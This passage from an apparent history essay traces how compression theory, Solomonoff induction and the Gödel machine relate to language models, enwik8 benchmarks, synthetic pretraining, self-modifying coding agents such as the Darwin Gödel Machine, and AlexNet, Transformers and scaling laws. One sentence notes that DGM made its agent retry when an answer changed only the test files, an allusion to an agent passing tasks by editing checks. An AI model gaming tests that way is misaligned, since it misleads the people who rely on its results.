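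The link between language modelling and compression does not depend on Solomonoff or AIXI. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can be shorter on average than the ideal length, and in the same paper he generated imitation English from the statistics of letters and words. In 1951 he measured how well people guess the next letter of a text and estimated that English contains roughly one bit of information per letter. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces the link to these two papers, which appeared more than a decade before Solomonoff's theory.

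Solomonoff's theory adds an answer to the question of which predictor to use when nobody knows where the data came from. Each computable predictor q has a weight in his mixture set by its program length, ℓ(q), so the mixture's probability S for a text x is at least that weight times q's own probability. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

If some predictor with a 10,000-bit program can compress a file to a million bits, the mixture compresses it to at most 1.01 million bits, even if we don't know in advance which predictor that is. The guarantee is strong, but nobody can run the mixture, and training a neural network on text doesn't require it.

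### The Hutter Prize

Hutter, Jim Bowery and Matt Mahoney offered 50,000 euros to people who could compress the first 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia into a smaller file than previous winners had. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, because otherwise a contestant could hide the text inside it. In 2020 Hutter raised the prize money tenfold and extended the text to a billion bytes. In an interview at the time, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter*, he explained that he saw no "difference between compression, understanding and prediction".

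The theory clearly influenced the prize. Hutter designed the prize, and *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, describes it as based on Solomonoff's theory. The prize's influence on language models is less clear. The leading entries were versions of PAQ, a family of compressors that combine the predictions of many small models. Neural networks had also compressed text before the prize existed. Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil published such a system in 1994, and Mahoney published a faster one in 2000.

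The rule about program size also discourages the approach that later succeeded, which was to train large networks in advance on huge amounts of text. By 2013 the winning entry took up about 16 million bytes. A neural network with 21 million weights, tiny by today's standards, takes up over 40 million bytes at 2 bytes per weight. A contestant can get around this by writing a decompressor that trains the network from scratch as it recovers the text, so that only the training code counts. But such a network can learn only from the text it is compressing. Modern language models do well because they are trained on vastly more text and store what they learn in billions of weights.

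### Graves's networks and enwik8

The 100-million-byte file, enwik8, probably mattered more than the prize. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013) used it to train a network that wrote imitation Wikipedia pages. Graves was a former IDSIA student and may well have known Hutter's theory first-hand.

His network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), whose memory cells can store information over many steps. It had seven layers of 700 cells and 21.3 million weights. It read the text one byte at a time and gave a probability to each of the 205 possible next symbols. After training on the first 96 million bytes, it scored 1.67 bits per character on the last 4 million. When Graves let it keep learning during the test, as compressors do, its score improved to 1.33. The prize winner scored 1.28, and common programs such as zip scored above 2.

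The network was further behind than these figures suggest. The winner's score covered the whole file and included the size of the program. Graves tested the network on only the last 4% of the text, after four training passes through the rest, and did not count the network's size.

Graves gave practical reasons for choosing this data. Wikipedia has foreign words, web addresses and page markup that ordinary text collections leave out, and an article's topic can persist for thousands of words. The data affected how he trained the network, since he kept the text in its original order and let the network carry its memory across 10,000 characters. When generating text, the network could close brackets and markup it had opened much earlier. But its basic design came from elsewhere. LSTMs already held records in speech and handwriting recognition, and Graves also used them on newspaper text and pen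 strokes in the same paper.

Graves also rejected the idea behind the prize, which was Hutter's hope that better compression would lead to understanding. He used the data, but thought it was "futile to expect meaningful language" from a machine with no experience of the world that language describes.

Wikipedia was an obvious source of text in any case. *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015) lists earlier experiments on it. In one from 2011, Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, and two colleagues trained a network to predict characters in Wikipedia text without the markup.

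After Graves's paper, enwik8 became a standard test. *Grid Long Short-Term Memory* (2015) reports that a new network with 8.8 million weights beat larger ones on it. *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reports a score of 1.32 for another design, which matched the best neural network of the time but trailed the best compressors. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, later overtook the compressors. In 2019 Zihang Dai and colleagues reached 0.99 with Transformer-XL, and OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 0.93 without training on the file. OpenAI had removed Wikipedia pages from its training data.

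| System | Year | Bits per character on enwik8 |
|---|---|---|
| Graves's network, fixed during the test | 2013 | 1.67 |
| Graves's network, learning during the test | 2013 | 1.33 |
| Hutter Prize winner, including its program | By 2013 | 1.28 |
| Multiscale network | 2016 | 1.32 |
| Transformer-XL | 2019 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 2019 | 0.93 |

The scores are only roughly comparable, because researchers divided the file in different ways and most left out the size of their programs.

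A popular test can steer design toward whatever improves the score, and on enwik8 a longer memory helps. Of the designs tested on it, the one most likely to have influenced later language models is OpenAI's Sparse Transformer from 2019, which needs less computation for long inputs because each position uses only some of the earlier ones. GPT-3 used a similar pattern in alternate layers. But Rewon Child and colleagues tested the Sparse Transformer on images and audio as well as enwik8, and every group working with Transformers knew that long inputs required a lot of computation. For most researchers, enwik8 seems to have been a convenient file of the right size. Without the prize, they would very probably have compared their networks on another extract from Wikipedia, with much the same results.

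### What Sutskever said about compression

Sutskever has made the strongest claim that compression theory guided the development of language models. In an August 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, he described compression as a way to understand unsupervised learning, which is learning from unlabelled data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, he dated the idea to 2016 and chose to present it because he could not discuss OpenAI's current technical work.

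Sutskever started from a gap in the theory. For learning from labelled examples, theorists can prove that a program which does well on enough training examples will also do well on new ones. They had no comparable explanation for why predicting unlabelled text should help with a different task, such as judging whether a review is favourable. According to *Ilya Sutskever*, a summary of the talk, his central proposal was that compression can fill this gap.

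Suppose a large collection of unlabelled text compresses to 1,000,000 bits and a small set of labelled reviews to 5,000. If a good compressor gets both together into 1,003,000 bits, it has saved 2,000 bits by finding patterns they share. A better compressor finds more of these patterns, and an ideal one would find them all, so no other method could get more help with the reviews from the unlabelled text. Sutskever expressed this ideal with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, and treated training a large neural network as a practical approximation to the search for that program. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* recounts a listener's objection that the order of the data does not affect Kolmogorov complexity but does affect how a neural network trains.

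A lecture from the period supports Sutskever's recollection. At MIT in early 2018, months before OpenAI published the first GPT model, he told students that the shortest program that fits the data gives the best possible generalisation. So he held the idea, or something very close to it, at the time.

OpenAI's papers gave other reasons for the work. According to a book chapter from Manning, Sutskever has used the company's 2017 research on product reviews to illustrate prediction as compression. He co-wrote the paper, in which a network learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and one of its units turned out to track whether a review was positive. The paper presents this as a study of whether predicting text one byte at a time can produce features useful for other tasks. It mentions the Hutter Prize data only as an example of the small datasets used in earlier work, and explains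 that the researchers wanted reviews because they were studying sentiment.

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) also explains that the researchers chose a multiplicative LSTM because it learned faster than an ordinary one in their trials. Ben Krause and colleagues had developed this network in 2016 and tested it on several datasets, including enwik8, so Hutter's data played a small part in its history. OpenAI replaced it with a Transformer in 2018 for the first GPT model. The paper on that model justified training on unlabelled text by the shortage of labelled examples, and judged the model by its scores on language tasks.

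Authors often leave private motives out of their papers, so this does not refute Sutskever. The idea probably made him more confident that predicting text was worth pursuing at scale. The theory would then have had an influence through him, but it was the theory of short programs and compression, which does not involve an agent. A reading list that circulated online in 2024 as Sutskever's recommendations is a closer link to AIXI, because it included Legg's thesis. Nobody has confirmed that the list is complete or genuine, and it seems to date from after the first GPT models.

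Sutskever had also been training networks to predict characters since 2011, five years before the date he gave for the idea. In 2015 Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google trained a network to predict text before teaching it to classify documents, the same basic method used for the first GPT model. Others would very probably have scaled up this method without the compression argument, though perhaps somewhat later and with less conviction.

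### Existing language models as compressors

Hutter and Veness co-wrote "Language Modeling Is Compression" with Delétang and others, and it was published a month after Sutskever's talk. They combined arithmetic coding with existing language models, including DeepMind's Chinchilla, and tested the combination on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

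| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla with 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

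Chinchilla was trained mainly on text but still beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech. The paper's abstract gives even better figures, 43.4% and 16.4%. The small Transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, made images and speech more than twice as large. Delétang and colleagues attribute the difference to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the patterns in its input without changing its weights. Chinchilla's score on Wikipedia is less impressive than it looks because its training data included Wikipedia.

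The last column follows the rules of the Hutter Prize, which count the model as part of the compressed size. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, 140 times as much as the text, so it would need to compress terabytes of data to be worth its size. For any given amount of text, there is a model size beyond which adding weights increases the total. Language model developers ignore this limit because they don't have to send the weights with each file.

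"Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly" offers better support for Hutter's original intuition. It reports that across about 30 language models, average scores on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics rise almost in a straight line as compression improves. Hutter seems to have been right that compression and intelligence go together, and he offered a prize based on that idea long before capable language models existed. But the developers of these models had their own reasons for trying to predict text better, and the theory explained their success only afterwards.

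### Training on the output of random programs

More recently, researchers have used Solomonoff's theory to create training data. Random coin tosses produce a string of 1,000 zeros with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If a 50-bit program prints that string, random tosses produce the program with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. Running random programs therefore gives data with far more regular patterns than choosing each bit at random. A network that learned to predict such data perfectly would make the same predictions as Solomonoff's mixture, within the limits set on the programs' length and running time.

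Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this with standard neural networks. They generated random programs in a variant of BF, the tiny programming language that Legg and Veness had used for AIQ, and ran each for up to 1,000 steps to produce at most 256 symbols. As a check, they also trained networks on sequences from random context trees. The largest Transformers and LSTMs matched CTW, the predictor used in MC-AIXI and provably the best one for these sequences.

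The programs' output was harder to learn from. Larger networks predicted it better, and Transformers trained on it became slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But Transformers did badly on sequences longer than those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee their networks were universal in Solomonoff's sense. They also acknowledged that human text is much closer to the tasks people care about, and suggested mixing it with the programs' output.

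In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) tested the idea on real text. He replaced the random programs with LSTMs that had random weights. Each batch of data came from a new LSTM, which turned random or partly structured strings into new ones. Some of the output became input for later LSTMs, which made the patterns richer. Bloem proved that each extra round can only widen the range of patterns the data covers, but weakens the guarantee for the simpler ones.

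He trained four Transformers on about 20 million of these strings, or roughly 10 billion characters. From the dimensions he gives, the models had between about 30 million and 430 million weights. Without training on any real data, they predicted Wikipedia text (enwik8), a German book and computer code better than a simple model that counts which characters tend to follow which. The larger Transformers did better on this real data. On most of the artificial tests, the Transformers failed to beat the same simple model, even on a task as easy as repeating six bits in reverse order.

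Bloem then trained a model of about 70 million weights further on Wikipedia, and separately on the source code of Linux. It reached about the same final accuracy as a model trained from scratch, but needed about a million fewer sequences of real data, equal to about five passes through enwik8. It still used more computing overall, because it had first trained on 20 million artificial sequences. The method would be worthwhile only if many tasks shared one pre-trained model or if real data ran out. Bloem wrote that it "remains to be seen" how the effect plays out at scale, and that the method might never be economical.

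Work in 2026 has moved from replacing real text to preparing models to learn from it. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training on the output of simple algorithms before ordinary data, and reports benefits for language, code and informal mathematics that persist after further training on specific tasks. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses data from grids of cells repeatedly updated by a small neural network. A Transformer trained first on this data later learned language faster and predicted it better, and the data worked better as a first stage than web text.

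It is unclear whether any large laboratory trains its models this way. The companies behind the leading models reveal little about their training data. Many use synthetic text, but most of the synthetic text they have described comes from other language models rather than random programs.

The research by Grau-Moya and Bloem is the best-documented case of AIXI's prediction half influencing a method for training language models. Both papers derive their training data from that theory. But linguists had already been training language models on artificial languages for several years, and other researchers had tried simple synthetic tasks by 2021. In Bloem's comparison, random neural networks generated better training data than the random programs that follow Solomonoff's definition most closely, possibly because graphics processors can run the networks much faster. Some form of pretraining on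 artificial data would almost certainly have been developed without the theory. The theory mainly gave researchers a reason to make the data as varied as possible.

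## The Gödel machine and self-modifying coding agents

Language models have also made it possible to build programs that rewrite their own code, and several of these are named after Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine. Schmidhuber designed it partly in response to Hutter's AIXItl, the bounded version of AIXI. AIXItl's search procedure never changes, so the agent cannot learn to search faster. A Gödel machine can rewrite all of its software, including the part that looks for improvements.

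### Rewriting after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with two programs. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, that acts in the environment. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine. Its axioms, the statements it takes as true, describe how the hardware carries out each instruction, the initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and how to add up the reward.

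The second program looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that

$$u(\text{switch to the new code}) > u(\text{keep the old code and go on searching})$$

Here u is the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime. When the search succeeds, the machine runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's claim of optimality depends on how the machine values keeping its current code, which includes the value of any better rewrite it could make later. Suppose the machine expects a reward of 100 if it never changes, and a rewrite would raise this to 110. If it could expect 120 by searching longer and making a better rewrite, then the current code is already worth 120, and no proof in favour of the first rewrite exists. Any rewrite the machine makes must therefore be better than waiting for another. The same reasoning protects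 its goal, because it can change its definition of reward only if the change is better by the old definition.

This result assumes that the axioms are consistent, and its value depends on how accurately they describe the world. It also does not show that the machine will ever find a rewrite, since a machine that never changes itself satisfies the theorem too.

### Why nobody has built a full version

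The proof searcher tests programs that write proofs, and gives each one running time in proportion to its probability. With 32 possible instructions, a program of two instructions has a probability of 1/1,024. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search finds the proof after at most about 2 million steps. But a program of 20 instructions has a probability of about 1 in 10^30, and the searcher may take about 10^30 steps before it first tries that program. The search still has the best possible order of speed under Schmidhuber's theorem, because the slowdown for a given program does not grow with the difficulty of the task. He hoped that the machine would remove much of the slowdown by rewriting its own searcher, but it has to find the first proof with the original, slow searcher.

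Schmidhuber left open which useful theorems a practical machine should start with so that it doesn't have to prove them itself. He and Bas Steunebrink worked on possible implementations in 2011, but nobody has completed a full one.

Incompleteness is another limit. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some helpful changes because it can't prove they help. A more serious problem in practice is that nobody could hope to write down a proof for most useful changes to an AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps or confuses the agent depends on how the underlying language model was trained, and no known axioms describe that usefully.

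In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues had already built self-modifying learners that needed no proofs. The learners occasionally checked whether reward had come in faster since each change, and undid the change if it hadn't. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but the later systems named after it are closer to this earlier work.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI published the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) in May 2025. DGM improves a coding agent by rewriting its scaffold, the code that gives the agent's language model instructions and tools and organises its work. It leaves the model unchanged.

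DGM begins with an archive that contains one simple agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. DGM then repeats four steps.

1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children. The weight of an agent with score α and n such children is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so DGM is nearly three times as likely to pick the second agent.

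2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a programming task.

3. The parent carries out this task on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.

4. DGM tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. Any child that can still edit code enters the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

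About half of the children passed this last check in the main experiment. The successful changes were ones a human engineer might make. DGM gave the agent a way to view selected lines of a file and replace single passages. It also made the agent try again if its first answer changed only the test files, and later had a model choose the best of several attempts.

Zhang and colleagues ran DGM for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems reported in Python projects, and Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. On 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best open human-designed agent with results checked by the benchmark's maintainers scored 51.0% on the same tasks. On 50 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but on the full set it rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%. The smaller gain suggests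 that DGM had partly adapted to the tasks it used for selection.

The researchers also ran DGM with parts of the system switched off. In one run, the original agent made every change, so the agents it modified improved but it did not. In another, DGM kept only the latest working version of the agent. A third run kept the archive but always chose the best agent as the parent of the next one.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
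|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive eliminated nearly all of the gain. Without self-modification, the part taken from the Gödel machine, DGM still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench Verified and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Self-modification probably helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot varied by only a few points, but a single SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each, less than half as much.

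Some improvements worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold DGM had developed using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 19.0% for the starting scaffold. The Polyglot scaffold gained only about one point when Zhang and colleagues replaced o3-mini, the model used to test it, with either Claude model.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. The agent's 50% score is therefore a poor measure of how well it could program. Comparisons between scaffolds that use the same model on the same tasks are less affected,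 though a scaffold could still score higher by helping the model recall an answer.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the systems of 2026

DGM assumes that an agent which scores well on coding tasks will also be good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this is often wrong. The scores that DGM and a similar system used to choose parents correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with how well an agent's descendants eventually did. Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper, which first appeared in October 2025.

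Their system (HGM) scores a parent by the share of attempted tasks solved by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solved 30 of 60 tasks but its descendants solved only 18 of 60, while another solved 24 of 60 and its descendants solved 36 of 60. The first agent scored higher itself, but its clade solved 40% of its tasks and the second agent's clade solved 50%, so HGM favours the second. On the two benchmarks, this measure correlated with the later success of descendants at 0.63 and 0.78. HGM also tests agents one task at a time and can abandon a weak agent early.

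HGM reached 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified. Of its two rivals, DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), one reached 53.33% and the other 50%. HGM also used 2.38 times less processor time. The scores came from 60 tasks, so HGM solved only two more tasks than one rival and four more than the other. Wang and colleagues also tested the resulting agent with a stronger model on SWE-bench Lite, another set of tasks from the same source, where it matched the best human-designed agents whose results had been checked.

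The most detailed successor published in 2026 is the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM). Earlier systems based each proposed change on one failed task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, also let the agent compare its attempts at two tasks, which can reveal a repeated mistake, or compare its attempt with one by an agent from another branch of the tree. They used a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family and gave MGM and HGM the same starting agent, 200 tests and 24 rewrites.

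| Benchmark | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, about 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after training on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

MGM took 96 hours on SWE-bench Verified and 40 hours on Polyglot, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. HGM took about as long. The Polyglot gain is too large to be chance, and a test on the full set supported it. MGM leads HGM by three tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many times they could repeat the experiments.

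Their starting agent scored 68.3% without self-modification, well above the 50% that DGM reached after 80 rounds. The tasks were not identical, but better language models probably improved these agents more in a year than rewriting the scaffold did.

### What the later systems kept and dropped

All these systems keep Schmidhuber's aim, a program that gets better at improving itself, but they judge changes by testing instead of proof.

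| | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to adopt a change | Proof of higher expected reward | The child can still edit code, and its test score affects how often it becomes a parent |
| What it can rewrite | All of its software | The scaffold, but not the language model or the rule for choosing parents |
| Protection against bad changes | No change without a proof | An archive of older versions |
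| Chances to try | One life, with no repeats | Tests that it can rerun from the start |

Without the proof, the optimality claim no longer holds, because a change that raises a test score may make later improvements harder. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes an extension of DGM that can also edit its procedure for making changes, which brings it a little closer to the original Gödel machine, though the main experiments still used a fixed rule for choosing parents. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a second agent reviews the coding agent's work and the two evolve together.

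HGM has the closest mathematical link to the theory. Wang and colleagues proved that someone who knew the true value of every clade could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score counts, that tests are repeatable, and that searching for proofs uses no time or other resources. Schmidhuber designed his machine for a single life in which searching for proofs uses up limited time, so these assumptions remove much of the original problem. HGM also only estimates each clade's value, and the theorem does not establish how good the estimate must be.

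### Whether the theory was needed

Most of DGM's method comes instead from work on evolving computer programs through random changes and selection, which researchers have done since the 1980s. Language models made this far more effective because they can propose sensible changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Evolution through Large Models, which used a model trained on code in this way before DGM. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also used language models to propose programs and tests to select among them. These systems improve programs for an outside task, so the programs do not go on to rewrite themselves. DGM's rule for choosing parents came partly from Go-Explore, the Atari program that returned to places it had already reached, and Jeff Clune worked on both.

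Self-modification is the part most likely to have come from Schmidhuber, but other groups were building it too. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues described the Self-Taught Optimizer, in which a language model improves the scaffold it uses to improve programs. In April 2025, a month before DGM, Maxime Robeyns and colleagues published SICA, which rewrites its own code and keeps building on its best version. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random selection of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Neither system needs the Gödel machine's axioms or its theorem. Their developers may well have known of Schmidhuber's work, but the idea of machines that design better machines goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s.

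The Gödel machine nevertheless gave the developers of Gödel Agent (2024) and DGM a goal, and it probably encouraged them to have each agent propose changes to itself. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Gödel Agent as the first system of this kind to use a language model and take inspiration from the Gödel machine. Zhang and colleagues described DGM as an attempt to realise the "long-held dream" of building a Gödel machine.

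The best evidence that the Gödel machine influenced an algorithm comes from HGM. Wang and colleagues wrote that they judged agents by their descendants because the Gödel machine considers only the current program and its successors when it decides on a change. This is a documented step from the theory to a working rule, which appears to have saved computing time. But since 2006, Monte Carlo tree search had scored moves by the results of everything that followed them. Once researchers had a tree of agents, someone would probably have tried the same thing within a year or two, even without the Gödel machine.

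These systems have had a modest effect on AI capabilities so far. DGM performed worse than the best commercial coding agents of its time, and most of the published gains were measured on small sets of programming tasks. Self-modifying coding agents would very probably have arrived in the same years without the Gödel machine, because they depended on language models that could edit a large program without breaking it.

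## How the main deep learning advances were found

The language models behind self-modifying coding agents came from a separate history of deep learning research. Three well-documented advances in that history made a large difference: AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012; the Transformer, from 2017; and the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022, which developers use to decide how large a model to train and on how much data. The researchers explained at the time what they were working on and why, so we can compare these advances with the cases that involve AIXI.

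### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wanted to build a program that could name the main object in a photograph. ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million labelled photographs, had recently given researchers far more examples to train on, and its annual contest used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. Most contestants designed features by hand, such as summaries of the edges in each patch of an image, and trained a simple classifier on them. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's entry, AlexNet, was a convolutional network with 60 million weights that learned its features from the pixels.

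The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. A single AlexNet network had an error rate of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of images, lowered this to 15.3%. The best competing entry had an error rate of 26.2%.

The three researchers reasoned that so many images called for a large model, but that the model could not learn everything from even ImageNet, so its design had to include some knowledge of images. They applied the same filters everywhere in an image, which built in some of that knowledge and greatly reduced the number of weights to learn. They also considered how little information the labels contain. Choosing one of 1,000 labels takes about 10 bits, so 1.2 million images provide about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. To stop the network from memorising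 its examples, they trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the images and switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each training step.

The researchers who built AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, settled much of its design by trial. A small test network learned six times as fast when each unit replaced negative values with zero instead of using the usual S-shaped curve. Removing any one of the five convolutional layers made the results worse, although each held no more than 1% of the weights. Hardware limited the size of the network. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games, and the researchers split the network between them because it did not fit on one. They expected faster cards and larger datasets to improve the results without any new ideas.

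Some theory existed beforehand. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the network's error. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that Hinton and his colleagues popularised the method but were not the first to discover it, and that Yann LeCun then used it to recognise handwriting. The convolutional design came from Kunihiko Fukushima, who had modelled it on studies of the visual system. In 1989, theorists showed that a large enough network can represent any continuous function, but this does not mean that training will find the right weights. Theorists' standard limits on test error were too loose to be useful for a network with many more weights than training examples.

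In a 2017 reprint of their paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that backpropagation had disappointed people in the 1980s because deep networks needed far more labelled data and computation than anyone had then. Other groups were close to the same result. Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, Hutter's former institute, won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 with convolutional networks trained on graphics cards, and they did not use AIXI either.

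### The Transformer

The Transformer came from research on machine translation. The leading systems at the time were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a memory after each word. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a computer cannot process the words at the same time, and training is slow. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and kept only attention, a mechanism that earlier translation systems had used alongside it.

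Attention lets each word collect information from the others. The network turns every word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, and computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the words. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how relevant one word is to another, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the network is processing "it" in "the cat slept because it was tired". "Cat" has a score of 16 and "slept" has a score of 0. If each key has 64 numbers (d_k), the formula divides the scores by 8, the square root of d_k, which gives 2 and 0. Ignoring the other words, "cat" then gets a weight of 0.88 and "slept" gets 0.12, so the new representation of "it" comes mostly from "cat".

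Vaswani and colleagues had a small theoretical argument for the division. If the numbers in queries and keys vary independently with a variance of 1, their raw scores have a variance of 64. Without the division, "cat" would get more than 99.9999% of the weight, and small changes to the scores would barely change the weights, leaving little signal for training. They only suspected that this explained why an earlier experiment had found that unscaled attention did badly with long keys.

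"Attention Is All You Need" gave three reasons for using attention throughout the Transformer. First, a computer can process all the words at once. Second, information can pass between any two words in one step, whereas a recurrent network takes 49 steps to carry it from the first word to the fiftieth. Sepp Hochreiter and others had already shown that long paths make such connections hard to learn. Third, attention needs less computation for short texts. For a sentence of n words, each represented by d numbers, the work per layer grows as n² × d for attention and n × d² for a recurrent network. With 512 numbers per word, attention needs about a tenth as much computation as a recurrent network for 50 words, but about four times as much for 2,000 words. The third reason therefore applied to translating sentences and does not explain the Transformer's later success with long documents.

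The main experiment was a standard English-to-German translation test. BLEU scores measure how closely a translation matches human ones, and higher is better.

| System | BLEU score | Arithmetic operations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system, partly trained by reward | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| Convolutional system | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| Several convolutional systems combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 |
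| Transformer, base version | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, large version | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The base version beat the best earlier combination with about a twenty-third of the computation. It trained in 12 hours on eight graphics processors.

Vaswani and colleagues also chose many of the details by trial and error. The Transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. A version with one head scored 0.9 points below the best setting, and one with 32 heads was also worse. The researchers had a mathematical reason for marking each word's position with sine and cosine waves, but positions learned by the network worked equally well. The paper's contribution note credits one author with testing "countless model variants".

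"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, cites no theory of agency among its 40 references. It does cite Graves's 2013 paper, which used Hutter's Wikipedia file, but only as an example of a network that generates each symbol from the previous ones. Three other designs from 2016 and 2017 were also meant to reduce step-by-step computation, so a fast replacement for recurrent networks would probably have appeared without the transformer, though it might not have worked as well.

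### Scaling laws

By 2020 the Transformer had made it practical to train very large models, and developers with limited computation had to choose between training a larger model and training a smaller one on more text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models at OpenAI and fitted curves to the results. A model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, fell as a power of its size, its data and its computation, so each tenfold increase in one of these reduced the loss by about the same fraction. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the exact depth and width of the network hardly mattered.

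Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should train very large models on relatively little data. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much computation should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text.

Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. One of their fitted formulas was

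$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the loss that would remain no matter how large both became. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion weights, on about 300 billion tokens. By this formula, Gopher's limited size added 0.05 to its loss and its limited data added 0.25, so the model was much too large for the amount of text.

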